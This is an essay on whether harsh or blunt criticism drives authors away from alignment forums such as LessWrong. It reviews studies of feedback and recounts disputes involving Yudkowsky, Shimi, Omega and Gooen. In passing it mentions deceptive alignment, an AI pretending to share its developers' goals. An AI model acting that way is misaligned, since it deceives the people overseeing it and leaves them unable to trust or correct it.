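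The ban on Achmiz allows another comparison. If he was discouraging authors, those he often commented on should have posted more after he left, relative to similar authors he had rarely addressed. Researchers would have to allow for people who left in protest at the ban, and for authors who had left long before it and never heard about it. They should also look for the missing authors on other sites, because someone who has moved to a personal blog is still publishing. Since the claim is about good authors, judges who don't know the authors' names could then rate the posts.

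Sting proposed the simpler test of collecting statements from authors who left because of Achmiz and checking whether their combined karma exceeds his 17,000. But a talented newcomer who gave up after one post would add almost nothing to that total, and someone who never posted would add nothing. To learn about these people, researchers could ask a random sample of registered readers why they don't post, without mentioning harshness first. The sample should include enough alignment researchers to compare with other readers, since their reasons for staying away may differ.

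LessWrong could run its own small experiment, though with far fewer people than studies of larger sites have followed. Davis thought the moderators should have done more to publicise blocking, while Habryka doubted that telling authors they needn't answer every question would change much. The site could show half of its new authors a short note saying they may leave questions unanswered, and let them block commenters from their first posts. Six months later, it could compare how many good posts each half had written and how many errors readers had caught in them.

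## What do studies of harsh feedback outside these forums show?

The dispute over authors who left LessWrong rests mostly on testimony. Researchers elsewhere have better data from tracking Wikipedia editors after insults and rejections, surveying scientists about their peer reviews, and running experiments in classrooms and at a machine-learning conference. But few of these researchers compared blunt criticism with harsh criticism, and few of the people they studied were defending a research agenda in public.

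### Insults on Wikipedia

Every registered Wikipedia editor has a talk page where others can leave messages. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, gathered all 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. They scored the comments with a program called Perspective and counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six features, such as insult, profanity or threat. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten human raters would say the comment has that feature.

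For each recipient, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before the comment and the 100 days after it. Editors tend to drift away anyway, so the researchers subtracted the change among similarly active editors who had received an ordinary comment:

Δ = (after − before, toxic) − (after − before, ordinary)

On English Wikipedia, the researchers found that editors who received a toxic comment lost about 1.2 active days relative to a comparison group. The loss ranged from 0.3 days on Italian Wikipedia to 1.9 on French Wikipedia. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, if editors who received a toxic comment went from 20 active days to 17 while the comparison group went from 20 to 18.2, the loss would be 3 days minus 1.8, or 1.2 days.

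This loss is small per person, but multiplying it by the 80,307 people on English Wikipedia who had received at least one toxic comment gives about 265 years of lost editing days. That total assumes that the comments caused the whole difference.

In all six languages, editors were more likely to leave for good after a contribution that drew a toxic comment than after one that didn't. Newcomers were especially vulnerable, and those who received a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. Most departures have nothing to do with insults, though. About 47 per cent of English Wikipedia's editors leave after a single edit, while someone who has made 100 edits has only a 0.7 per cent chance of stopping there.

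The main weakness is that a fight over an article could cause both the insult and the departure. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge this. They called the preprint *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, but in the journal version they claim only an association. They also cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedians in which 20 per cent of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while. That supports a causal reading, although the respondents had volunteered for the survey.

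The study mostly measured extreme harshness. Among the sample comments the researchers published, one that accuses the recipient of trashing other people's work scores 0.49, one about the recipient's "vile judgemental filth" scores 0.62, and a threat to force somebody off the site scores 0.72. All three fall below the study's threshold for toxicity. The imaginary critic's comment that a deception probe was "amateur work dressed up as safety research" would probably fall below it too, and Achmiz's "Hm." almost certainly would.

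On English Wikipedia, the researchers still found a loss with every threshold above 0.3, and the loss was greater for more severe comments. But lowering the threshold adds milder comments without removing the death threats, so these checks don't isolate the effect of a mild insult.

### Rejection without insults

Wikipedia editors can also undo, or "revert", one another's edits. A revert is blunt feedback because it rejects the work and doesn't have to come with an explanation. In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) sampled 200,000 reverted edits and 200,000 unreverted ones, each by a different person. They excluded vandalism and self-reverts, then compared each editor's activity in the week before the edit with their activity in the four weeks after it.

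In the first week, activity fell by about 0.1 standard deviations among reverted editors and rose by about 0.3 among the others. In the researchers' statistical model, reverted editors also had roughly half the odds of still editing eight weeks later.

The reverted editors who stayed seemed to learn from the experience. The share of their edits that others reverted fell by about four percentage points, from an underlying rate of 11 per cent. This was partly because they became more cautious, changing 75 to 100 fewer words per edit than the comparison group. To allow for that, Halfaker and colleagues multiplied the number of words each editor added by the number of later revisions in which those words survived. On this measure, reverted editors improved more than the others, even when the average included those who quit.

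This calculation is what the LessWrong dispute needs, because it compares the work lost when people leave with the improvement in those who stay. But it covers only four weeks, and a newcomer who gives up might have contributed for years, so it omits nearly all of that loss. Some of the improvement may also have happened without any learning, since people usually do better after an unusually bad week.

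Editors who had already been highly productive also gained less from a revert than others did. If forum authors respond similarly, flat rejection improves the weakest contributors more than the people whose posts readers most want.

Reverted editors' activity recovered within two weeks when a newcomer had made the revert, but not within the four weeks of the study when the reverter had more than a year's experience. Halfaker and colleagues suggest that veterans may be worse at keeping people motivated, or better at spotting unhelpful editors and chasing them away, but they couldn't tell which from their data.

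This study is closer to a study of bluntness than Smirnov's, although the researchers recorded only the reverts and not the accompanying messages, some of which may have been rude. The editors also risked much less than a forum author does, because many edits take a few minutes and a revert rarely threatens anyone's reputation outside Wikipedia.

Other research suggests that criticism can keep people involved. Halfaker and colleagues cite work by Choi and others on newcomers to WikiProjects, groups of editors who share a subject. Constructive negative feedback led these newcomers to contribute relatively more, while positive feedback did not. A study of online posting excerpted in National Affairs' *Selling advice* found that people posted more after negative feedback from other users than after no feedback, and found no evidence that it drove them away. The researchers thought users were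 trying to maintain their reputations. However, this study compared negative feedback with no feedback, and people who prefer criticism to silence may still prefer civil criticism to harsh criticism.

### Unprofessional and vague peer reviews

Scientists who submit papers resemble alignment researchers more than Wikipedia editors do, because they have often spent months on original work and their careers depend on how others judge it. *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM* (Silbiger and Stubler, 2019) surveyed 1,106 scientists, 58 per cent of whom had received an unprofessional review. Members of groups underrepresented in science were the most likely to report that such reviews had directly damaged their scientific aptitude, productivity and career advancement.

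The respondents to Silbiger and Stubler's survey were self-selected. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* points out that the survey recruited through social media, mailing lists and emails to colleagues and department chairs. Someone who still remembers a cruel review has more reason to fill in such a survey than someone who has never had one. Respondents also estimated the harm themselves, and they may not know how their careers would otherwise have gone.

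Nor does the 58 per cent mean that most reviews are cruel. If an author receives 30 reviews over a career and each has a 3 per cent chance of being unprofessional, the chance of receiving at least one is

1 − 0.97³⁰ = 0.60

Even a rare kind of review can eventually reach most scientists. Silbiger and Stubler asked about demeaning remarks, and they praise reviewers who write detailed criticism, so their survey is evidence about harshness. A reviewer who calmly explains that a proof fails would not count as harsh.

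Authors at AI conferences also often complain that reviews are vague. At a computational linguistics conference in 2023, they flagged 12.9 per cent of reviews as poor, mainly because the criticisms were vague or superficial. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tried to improve such reviews at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which received more than 11,000 submissions.

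The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on an AI model from 2024 checked it for three problems: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then privately suggested improvements to the reviewer, who was free to ignore them. The papers' authors never saw the suggestions.

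Reviewers who received suggestions changed their reviews 26.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.4 per cent for the control group. The comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, because the first figure leaves out selected reviews that were already good enough to need no advice. Even if none of those had changed, the rate among all the selected reviews would still have been 22 per cent. Machine-learning researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Reviewers and authors also wrote more to each other in the discussion that followed.

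Of the people in these studies, ICLR's reviewers are the most similar to alignment researchers, since alignment papers also go to machine-learning conferences. But the trial provides little evidence of what removing insults would achieve, because most of the advice was about vagueness and the main results combine all three problems. Thakkar and colleagues also measured what critics wrote, and longer reviews aren't necessarily more accurate.

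The trial does bear on the complaint that better manners take too much effort. The system checked each review in about a minute for about 50 cents, and the reviewer kept full control of the criticism. A forum could offer commenters the same private advice before they post. The critic who writes "Hm." might then add a sentence saying what is wrong, which would make the comment blunter and probably less irritating.

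### Attention to the work and attention to the person

People may do worse work after criticism even if they keep working. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from earlier research. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical person above about two-thirds of those who received none. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain why some interventions helped and others hurt.

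Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback moves a person's attention between three levels: the details of the task, the motivation to do it, and the self. Their results suggested that feedback works less well as attention moves away from the task and towards the self. For example, "this is amateur work" may leave someone wondering whether they are an amateur, while "the test prompts use the same templates as the training prompts" will probably make them think about the prompts.

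This is the best theoretical reason for treating bluntness and harshness differently, but it is only indirect evidence. The earlier studies did not set out to compare the two, and Kluger and DeNisi warned that the effects also depended on still poorly understood features of the task. An author can also take an impersonal objection personally, especially if the objection is that five years of work rest on a mistake.

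Contempt directs attention to the person almost by definition. Melwani and Barsade (2011), who studied contempt at work, describe it as a signal that the recipient is inferior and not good enough to belong to the group. They cite a review of 88 experiments on exclusion, in which excluded people felt worse, thought less of themselves and became more energised. They might put that energy into a better draft or an angry reply. A senior researcher who already belongs to the group can dismiss the signal more easily than a newcomer who is unsure of belonging.

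### High standards and a stated belief

If criticism causes trouble because of what it implies about a person, a critic might prevent this by stating the intended meaning. *The mentor's dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999) tested this with Black and white undergraduates who received detailed, largely negative comments on their essays from a white reviewer. One group got only the criticism, a second also got general praise for their enthusiasm and writing style, and a third also read that the reviewer had high standards and believed the student could meet them.

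Black students who received criticism alone were much more likely than white students to think the reviewer was biased, and they reported the least motivation. Adding praise helped only a little. The racial difference in perceived bias disappeared when the criticism came with the statement about standards and ability. In a second experiment, mentioning high standards without the reassurance about ability left Black students less motivated than white students.

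Many forum users who want kinder criticism recommend starting with something nice, as Marshall did. In these experiments, students reported feeling more motivated when the critic left the criticism intact and explained why they had bothered to write it. Nobody checked whether the students wrote better essays.

In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues moved the experiment into classrooms. In the first of three studies, 44 seventh-grade students wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers marked it up as usual. The researchers then attached a handwritten note from the teacher. Half of the notes explained the comments by saying "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The others said only that the student would have feedback on the paper. The teachers did not know which students got which note.

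In the often-quoted result, 71 per cent of Black students who got the encouraging note revised their essays, against 17 per cent of those who got the plain one. Those figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for the students' sex, teacher and first draft. The raw figures were 64 and 27 per cent, or seven of 11 students against three of 11. Among white students, the raw figures were 82 and 64 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

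Because the effect depends on four children, it needs support from other evidence. Yeager and colleagues provided some in their second study, where the encouraging note improved the quality of the final drafts. In the first study, they also found that the note helped most among Black students who distrusted the school, though they called that result tentative.

Their third study is the most relevant to Crocker's rules because it trained the recipients of criticism rather than the critics. High-school students learned to interpret critical comments as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in them, and Black students' grades rose. This supports the idea in the SL4 text that people can learn to take criticism better. However, the students learned to see goodwill behind the criticism, whereas someone who declares Crocker's rules promises to cope even when the critic has no goodwill.

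None of these experiments included an insulting version, so they compare plain criticism with criticism plus a reason to trust the critic. Alignment researchers differ from the students in age and confidence, and few have a teacher's obligation to help the people they criticise. Still, forum users often face the same underlying problem of not knowing why someone is finding fault with them, and it may be worst for people who already suspect they are unwelcome.

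The note that accompanies the criticism also has to be true. Yeager and colleagues tested only students with B and C averages, partly because failing students might have found the note insincere. A critic who thinks an agenda is hopeless can't honestly tell its author that it will succeed with more work, but could write, "I've gone into this much detail because I think you'd want to know and could do something better with the next two years."

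The critic's rank may matter as much as the wording. HRD's *How negative feedback stifles creativity* describes research led by Yeun Joon Kim at the Rotman School of Management, in which people in creative jobs became less creative after criticism from superiors or peers and more creative after criticism from juniors. This resembles the Wikipedia result about reverts by veterans. But Kim's research covers negative feedback in general, not just harsh feedback, and managers have power over employees that few commenters have over authors.

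### What the critic gains

Onlookers may reward critics for being negative. The psychologist Teresa Amabile tested this in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983). According to The Dish (2014), she took two book reviews by the same *New York Times* critic, removed the critic's name, and edited each into a positive and a negative version. She asked 55 students to judge the reviewers, and they thought the negative ones were more intelligent, "by a lot" in Amabile's words, but also colder and crueller.

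According to the study's abstract, quoted in *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, people saw negative reviewers as smarter and more competent even when independent judges rated the positive review higher in quality and more forceful. In a companion study described in *The cruelty incentive* (2023), people became more critical when they believed their audience had higher status than they did. Together, the two results suggest that someone who wants to impress important people has an incentive to find fault, even when there isn't much to find.

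Important people are often present on alignment forums, and a newcomer hoping for a job could try to impress them with a clever objection. If readers assume negative critics are intelligent before checking their arguments, a combative critic would also lose less status for being wrong than Davis supposed.

Amabile's experiment has two limitations. Her students could judge the reviewers only by their prose, whereas forum readers can also read the post and see whether the criticism is fair, though some will vote after reading only the comment. More seriously, she compared negative reviews with positive ones. To test the effect of cruelty itself, she would have needed two equally negative reviews, one of them contemptuous. Her title suggests that cruelty makes a critic look brilliant, but disagreeing with the author may be enough to create that impression.

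The result also doesn't hold everywhere. Kim and Goodman, in *Are Critics More Credible?*, found that people considered negative product reviewers less credible and less persuasive than positive ones. They attribute this to people expecting product reviews to be favourable. If they are right, a critic's credibility depends on what readers expect. A negative comment would then hurt its writer's credibility less on LessWrong, where objections are normal, than on a shopping site. Moderators who want fewer sneers could try to change those expectations.

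### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Critics can stay quiet even when nobody insults them. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) studied whether people on Reddit forums hold back opinions that they think most of the forum rejects. In the theory it tested, each person who holds back makes the opinion look rarer, so the next person becomes less willing to express it.

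Researchers asked members of 12 political forums about 11 disputed topics, such as military spending. Participants chose the view they agreed with, estimated whether most members shared it, and rated how likely they would be to post it. When people thought they were in the minority, they said they were likely to post in only 27.9 per cent of cases. The paper gives the figure for majority views as 47.2 per cent in one place and 52.8 in another. These add up to 100, so one of them is probably the share who were not likely to post.

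People found it easier to vote for minority views than to post them. They were likely to upvote 65.4 per cent of the minority views they held if someone else posted them, compared with 83.0 per cent of majority views. A critic of a popular agenda may therefore have more support than the comments show, but others can vote for the criticism only after someone posts it.

People were more willing to post minority views on forums they considered diverse, and less willing on forums whose moderators removed more posts. The second finding surprised Zhao and colleagues, who had expected moderation to make people feel safer. One possible reason is that users can't tell whether moderators are removing posts for breaking rules or for dissenting. If so, a published explanation like Habryka's long post about banning Achmiz should discourage dissent less than a silent removal would, even if many readers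 disagree with the explanation.

The study's 439 responses came from only 58 people, who were predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary situation. Twelve forums are also too few to establish what moderation does, since the heavily moderated ones may differ in other ways. Zhao and colleagues did not measure bluntness or harshness, and a political opinion on Reddit differs from a technical objection that an author can check. On alignment forums, the most likely parallel to such an opinion is broad doubt about a whole research agenda.

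### Applying the results to alignment forums

When a discouraged Wikipedia editor stops editing, Wikipedia loses the work they would have done. An alignment researcher who leaves a forum can publish elsewhere, so the field loses less, unless they are a newcomer with nowhere else to publish.

Established users who stayed on LessWrong through its rougher arguments are also probably more tolerant than average, so an experiment on them could find that harshness does no harm. Wikipedia's newcomers had not been selected for tolerance in this way, so the results about them are the most useful guide to how harshness affects a forum's new authors.

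Even if the effect on newcomers carried over exactly, insults might not account for many lost authors. Only about 1.3 per cent of the English Wikipedia editors who had received a comment had ever received a toxic one. If a forum had 1,000 first-time authors, half of whom would normally post again, and ten of them (1 per cent) received an insult that severe, five of those ten would otherwise have returned. If the insult made them 1.8 times less likely to return, the forum would lose about two authors.

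Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 receive blunt but civil criticism, and that 200 of them would otherwise have returned. If the criticism discourages one in 20 of those 200, the forum loses ten people. These figures are invented, but they show how a small effect of common comments can outweigh a large effect of rare ones. The Wikipedia research is most informative about the rare ones. It is uncertain whether the common ones reduce or increase participation, since the WikiProject newcomers contributed more after constructive criticism.

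## Who publishes critiques of alignment agendas, and who stays silent?

Studies of harsh feedback follow the people who receive it, so they reveal little about critics who decide not to write. Nobody has good figures on such critics in alignment research, but a quarrel from 2021 shows the obstacles one of them thought he faced.

In September of that year Yudkowsky took questions in a private online chat, which appeared in edited form as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's.) The software hid who asked each question, even from him, and he told participants to use that anonymity to say what they really thought. When one of them asked about the AI safety community, he answered "Very grim." He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects sure to end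 in a publishable paper.

Yudkowsky then assessed individual researchers. He said Paul Christiano was trying to have foundational ideas, "and they're all wrong", though ten more people like Christiano might help. He expected Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late", but thought him exceptional for working towards anything important at all. He credited Stuart Armstrong with some good work on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Apart from a few such people, he saw a "vast desert" of work that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

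Christiano and Olah at least learned what he thought of them, but the other researchers he criticized could not tell which of the three adjectives applied to their work, or whether he had read it. "Fake" was also ambiguous, since it could mean that the research was empty or that the researchers were pretending.

### Shimi's rant and his apology

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who often advised newcomers, thought Yudkowsky was accusing people of pretending. In a long comment that he labelled a rant, he complained that MIRI dismissed everyone else's work and that readers took the dismissal too seriously. He argued that MIRI's own agendas were only very indirectly related to alignment. He wrote that its leading thinkers had followed whatever puzzles fascinated them and, when they stopped making progress, declared that nobody else was making any either.

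Shimi was especially frustrated about prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI systems built with roughly today's methods. He said that only Yudkowsky and a few others at MIRI thought this impossible, and that they had never given a good argument. But people deferred to MIRI because it had founded the field, and he kept having to tell stressed newcomers that they didn't need to master decision theory.

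Shimi also wrote that he could break "the taboo on criticizing MIRI" only when he was annoyed enough, and that he then did so too hard. If he was right, the taboo silenced calm critics but not angry ones, who are more likely to get things wrong, so it did not protect MIRI from harshness.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, welcomed the argument. He didn't want anyone to think they shouldn't push back on Yudkowsky, and he liked seeing people blurt out what they thought if they showed some restraint. He thought it was fine to disparage the whole field and equally fine to disagree. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised Christiano and Armstrong, and that MIRI helped pay for Armstrong's research.

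Bensinger later became more critical, worrying that Shimi had mixed his feelings with clearly false claims about people and had used the warning at the top to avoid saying which claims he stood by. Readers who upvoted the comment might have shared the frustration without believing the claims. Another participant then told Bensinger that he didn't realise how MIRI looked from outside, since so much of its public work concerned logic and decision theory. Bensinger accepted that Shimi had probably been exaggerating less than he had assumed, and apologised for jumping to conclusions.

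Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought people were confusing how hard alignment is with how powerful current techniques are. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who worries about ageing and finds that all his new allies are proposing treatments for cancer. He also disputed Shimi's claim that the debate was one-sided, arguing that machine-learning researchers could dismiss all of alignment on the same grounds. Ngo guessed that 95 per cent of them saw no problem or expected an easy solution. Someone replied that in a 2016 survey 39 per cent of AI researchers had called the problem important.

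Ngo persuaded Shimi to apologise. Shimi called his own comments "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable". He now thought Yudkowsky had meant that researchers were making an effort without really aiming to succeed, not that they were knowingly faking. He admitted that aggressive writing had felt snappier, and he regretted making it more unpleasant for MIRI to explain its views. He kept his concerns and linked to comments that he thought expressed them better.

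He also described what he should have written, which was a request for pointers to the reasons behind Yudkowsky's verdict. This is kinder, but it leaves out his complaint about deference. He could have kept the complaint and dropped the insults:

> I think newcomers defer to MIRI without checking its arguments, and some give up experiments they would be good at. What are the arguments that this work is fake?

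Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later told Shimi that the apology was "an unhealthy obeisance". Turner thought Yudkowsky often lowered the status of people who disagreed with him, for instance by praising his own expertise or claiming to have had their ideas first. Turner wrote that anger was a rational response to this, but that Shimi had "ended up the one humbled".

Shimi had misread a remark and attacked people because of it, so he had something to apologise for. But Turner was right that the apology was one-sided. Yudkowsky had described a large body of his colleagues' work with a word that can mean fraud, and Shimi took all the blame for the misunderstanding.

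It is harder to say whether there was a taboo. Readers upvoted the rant, and MIRI's spokesman answered it patiently. But in private, a couple of people told Shimi that they were annoyed too, and somebody else asked Bensinger why he had seemed to approve of the comment. When both camps use private messages, onlookers can't tell how common either view is.

### Eight published critiques

The critiques below were chosen to show a range of authors and tones. They are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often critics are blunt, anonymous or well received.

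| Critique | Author's standing | Named? | Manner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky on the alignment field (2021) | Co-founder of MIRI | Yes | Blunt and sweeping | Shimi's rant and a long debate |
| Shimi on MIRI (2021) | Alignment researcher | Yes | Angry, partly harsh | Upvotes, patient replies, then his apology |
| Aschenbrenner on several agendas (2023) | Former grantmaker | Yes | Blunt | OpenAI later hired him to work on alignment |
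| Pope on Yudkowsky's predictions (2023) | Doctoral student | Yes | Detailed | Thanks and follow-up questions |
| Omega on Redwood Research (2023) | A safety researcher and a non-technical co-author | No | Measured, with severe charges | Corrections, and an attack on its anonymity |
| Omega on Conjecture (2023) | The same | No | More personal | Mixed; Omega revised its advice |
| Mechanize's founders on Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Heads of an AI company | Yes | Blunt | Dispute over whether the target needed refuting |
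| A question about Yudkowsky's tone (2025) | Possible MIRI donor | Forum account | Apologetic | A discussion with Yudkowsky |

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked for a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he wrote that he was "really, really skeptical" of abstract work on decision theory by MIRI and similar researchers. He was also uneasy about scalable alignment, in which people use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. He feared that nobody would be sure whether the method had worked, leaving developers to gamble on releasing a system or hold back one that was safe.

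Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) answered an interview in which Yudkowsky predicted that AI would kill everyone. One reader with no background in machine learning thanked Pope for explaining the other side, but found the post so dense that they wrote a summary for themselves. Another asked whether his arguments would hold if a developer deliberately rewarded an AI for behaving badly.

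The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, criticised Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument for expecting AI to wipe out humanity. They complained that the two did not state their premises clearly or offer a theory that data could refute. One EA Forum user appeared to think the argument too weak to need a rebuttal. Another replied that many people in the community believed it, so somebody had to rebut it.

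*Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments* opens with "I don't want to ruffle any feathers". The writer was deciding whether to give to MIRI, and Yudkowsky's manner bore on MIRI's work because the institute had turned from research to communication. The writer had come to accept that some remarks they found discouraging helped other people, but still couldn't see why Yudkowsky would spend extra time on remarks to raise his own status or lower someone else's. In the discussion that followed, they told him they felt a "vague social debt" for having raised the matter publicly.

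In these cases, gentle critics did not clearly get better answers than blunt ones. A critique can also fail for reasons unrelated to tone. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment, its author complained that a commenter kept listing MIRI's mistakes without explaining how they affected the post's argument.

Most of the named authors criticised ideas, whereas the two critiques by Omega, a pseudonymous account on the EA Forum, evaluated organisations, including their staff, management and ties to funders. Omega picked groups that had received more than $10 million a year and had little outside evaluation.

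Omega's first subject was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that began work on AI safety in 2021 and had since received about $21 million. Omega thought Redwood had too few senior machine-learning researchers, communicated poorly with outside experts, produced too little for the money and burned out its staff. Omega showed Redwood a draft before publication, praised its willingness to abandon failing projects and suggested remedies for each problem.

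Omega was still blunt about Redwood's attempt to train a language model never to describe someone getting injured. The attempt fell well short, and Omega called this failure "wholly unsurprising" because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to solve similar problems.

A Berkeley professor who advised Redwood replied that a critic can tell the same story about any ambitious project that fails. People had predicted that many of the professor's own most successful projects would fail. In this case the professor blamed the execution, saying Redwood should have noticed sooner that its methods weren't working. Omega had mentioned the limited research background of Redwood's chief technology officer, but the professor rated him as the equal of research scientists at a top university. Some of Omega's contributors changed their minds about him.

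### Funders, friends and employers

Ozzie Gooen, who works on evaluating projects meant to improve the long-term future, has given the fullest account of why people in effective altruism hold back criticism. He relied on his own experience, other people's complaints and management books, and didn't try to measure how common the problem is. He wrote that there is a "massive difference" between a group that says it is open to criticism and one that people feel comfortable criticising.

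His simplest example is an employee deciding whether to criticise a friendly manager. The employee gains little by it, and Gooen asked whether it is worth even a 3 per cent chance of resentment. The reasoning that applied to Alan's friends, in the discussion of Crocker's rules, gives an answer. Speaking up pays only if the critic would lose less than

0.97 / 0.03 ≈ 32

times what they would gain. Most of the benefit of a good critique goes to other people, so the critic's own gain is usually small, while losing a career could easily cost 32 times as much.

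People were more afraid of funders than of managers. Gooen wrote that effective altruism had only a few funders and that they seemed to agree about most things, so offending one could feel like "a lifetime ban" from nearly all senior positions. He was nervous even though he knew many of them personally and respected them.

How much funders agree matters as much as how many there are. Suppose an organisation could apply to four funders, and each has a 3 per cent chance of resenting a critique. If they judge independently, the chance that all four resent it is 0.03⁴, or less than one in a million. If they all think alike, the chance is 3 per cent. A critic who would never worry about losing one of the four could reasonably worry about losing them all at once.

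Friendship has a similar effect. Gooen contrasted AI safety with global poverty, where GiveWell, a charity evaluator, began by assessing organisations whose leaders it didn't know. People who could evaluate work on the long-term future go to the same conferences as those they would be evaluating. Gooen considered one writer's annual reviews of the field strong, but they contained little negative feedback.

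Redwood, for example, had close ties to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the field and gave Redwood about $20 million. According to Omega, one of the foundation's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to one of the foundation's grantmakers, and many of the foundation's staff worked in an office that Redwood ran. A commenter replied that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible. That may be true, but a researcher who wanted to criticise Redwood could still reasonably wonder whether the foundation would hear about it.

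Employment is another reason for silence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains that AI companies do a growing share of the research on making their own models safe. A researcher at one of these companies may know exactly what is wrong with its agenda but be unable to publish the criticism without risking their job.

People with power also hold back from public criticism. Gooen had very rarely seen a funder publicly criticise an organisation, and he thought this was partly because outsiders would see it as bullying. He observed that Google's employees publicly criticise their managers far more than their managers criticise them. A commenter thought awkwardness had little to do with the managers' silence, since a manager can just fire someone. Gooen answered that middle managers often have to keep working with people they are unhappy with.

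As a result, applicants usually learn a funder's opinion only from a refusal. Someone who criticises a funder and is then turned down can't tell whether the criticism was the reason, so the funder looks vindictive even if it isn't. Gooen called the combination of public silence and private power "catastrophic for trust building".

A group of critics called ConcernedEAs wrote on the EA Forum that they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that deep criticism would not damage their careers, funding or social prospects. A costly signal is one that is hard to fake. Funders had already promised that applicants could speak freely. ConcernedEAs believed the funders were sincere but found the promise hard to trust because they saw few, if any, deep critiques winning funding.

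This is weak evidence that funders punish critics, since few critics may have applied or their proposals may have been poor. But it is a sensible reason to doubt a promise that is easy to make. A funder could address that doubt by paying for a severe evaluation of its own grants and publishing the result unedited.

The blogger behind *Ineffective Altruism*, which criticises the movement, reported a better experience in a comment on Gooen's essay, offering it as "one positive data point". Effective altruists regularly invited the blogger to speak, and responded more openly than many other communities the blogger belonged to. The blogger had still sometimes felt frightened, and warned that people making other criticisms from other positions might fare differently.

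A philosopher who had often criticised the movement found it stressful every time, and thought people who felt comfortable were wrong to assume that everyone did. A funder surrounded by people who mostly agree might hear plenty of small objections and conclude that everyone is speaking freely. The philosopher also knew many people who doubted the movement's focus on the distant future but had decided to say nothing, which the philosopher considered rational.

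### Does tone or self-interest explain the silence?

Niceness norms and self-interest should suppress different kinds of criticism. If people kept quiet mainly to avoid seeming unkind, they would hesitate over any criticism that might hurt, even of people with no power over them. Anonymity would help only a little, since readers can downvote an unkind post whoever wrote it. If they were mainly protecting jobs and grants, they would criticise powerless strangers freely, avoid criticising anyone who could harm them, and say more once they were anonymous.

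Most of the testimony fits self-interest better as an explanation for the silence. Gooen noticed many candid discussions of strategies and research directions in AI safety, but little public evaluation of the organisations pursuing them. ConcernedEAs said they stayed anonymous because of the risk to their prospects. Omega was clearly able to write in a measured way and still stayed anonymous.

Yet people may misreport their motives, since fear of retaliation is a more flattering reason for silence than a weak argument or an unfinished draft. The pattern Gooen noticed could also arise because criticising an organisation takes inside knowledge, while anyone can criticise a published idea.

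Niceness norms also have some effect. Gooen wrote that an author can be both honest and polite by adding enough nuance and repeated signs of respect, but that the result is slow to write and so long and dry that almost nobody will read it. Shimi, who did sign his name, described a barrier that he needed anger to overcome. The barrier protected one high-status institution, so it was not simply a norm of being nice to everyone.

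When a powerful person is harsh, the two explanations overlap, because onlookers also see from an insult what may happen to them if they disagree. A researcher quoted in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* said an overbearing exchange with Soares had ended their excitement about engaging with MIRI's circle.

Some critics stay silent because they are tired or expect no answer. A researcher at Google DeepMind wrote on LessWrong that they were worn out by arguing about theory there and would rather read papers and run experiments. In the discussion of Gooen's essay, someone pointed to two critical posts by a well-qualified author about deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI might pretend to share its developers' goals. One of the posts had drawn at most two comments that engaged with the subject, a response that might discourage even a critic who isn't afraid to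 speak out.

Effort also affects who publishes critiques. The critique of Redwood took Omega at least 50 hours. An anonymous author can't use the credit for that much work in a job application, and so loses some of the reputation a named author might hope to earn from it.

On this evidence, self-interest probably explains more of the silence about organisations and funders, while niceness norms have more effect on how people argue about ideas. So Crocker's rules would do little for the most cautious critics. A funder who has declared them can still read a critique calmly, sincerely conclude that the critic has poor judgement, and fund someone else.

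### What anonymity protects and what it costs

Anonymity removes most of the career risk for critics, and it can also protect their sources. Omega spoke to current and former Redwood staff and people who used the office that Redwood ran. They described trial periods of up to four months, and management firing people whose personal troubles had made them temporarily less productive. Omega knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, considered leaving or turned down work there because of its culture or lack of diversity. Few of them would have had much reason to say so publicly under their own names.

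But readers could not check these accounts. Omega withheld some details to protect its sources and warned readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. One reader also pointed out that any trust the authors had earned through their work in AI safety could not support their claims when the evidence was ambiguous.

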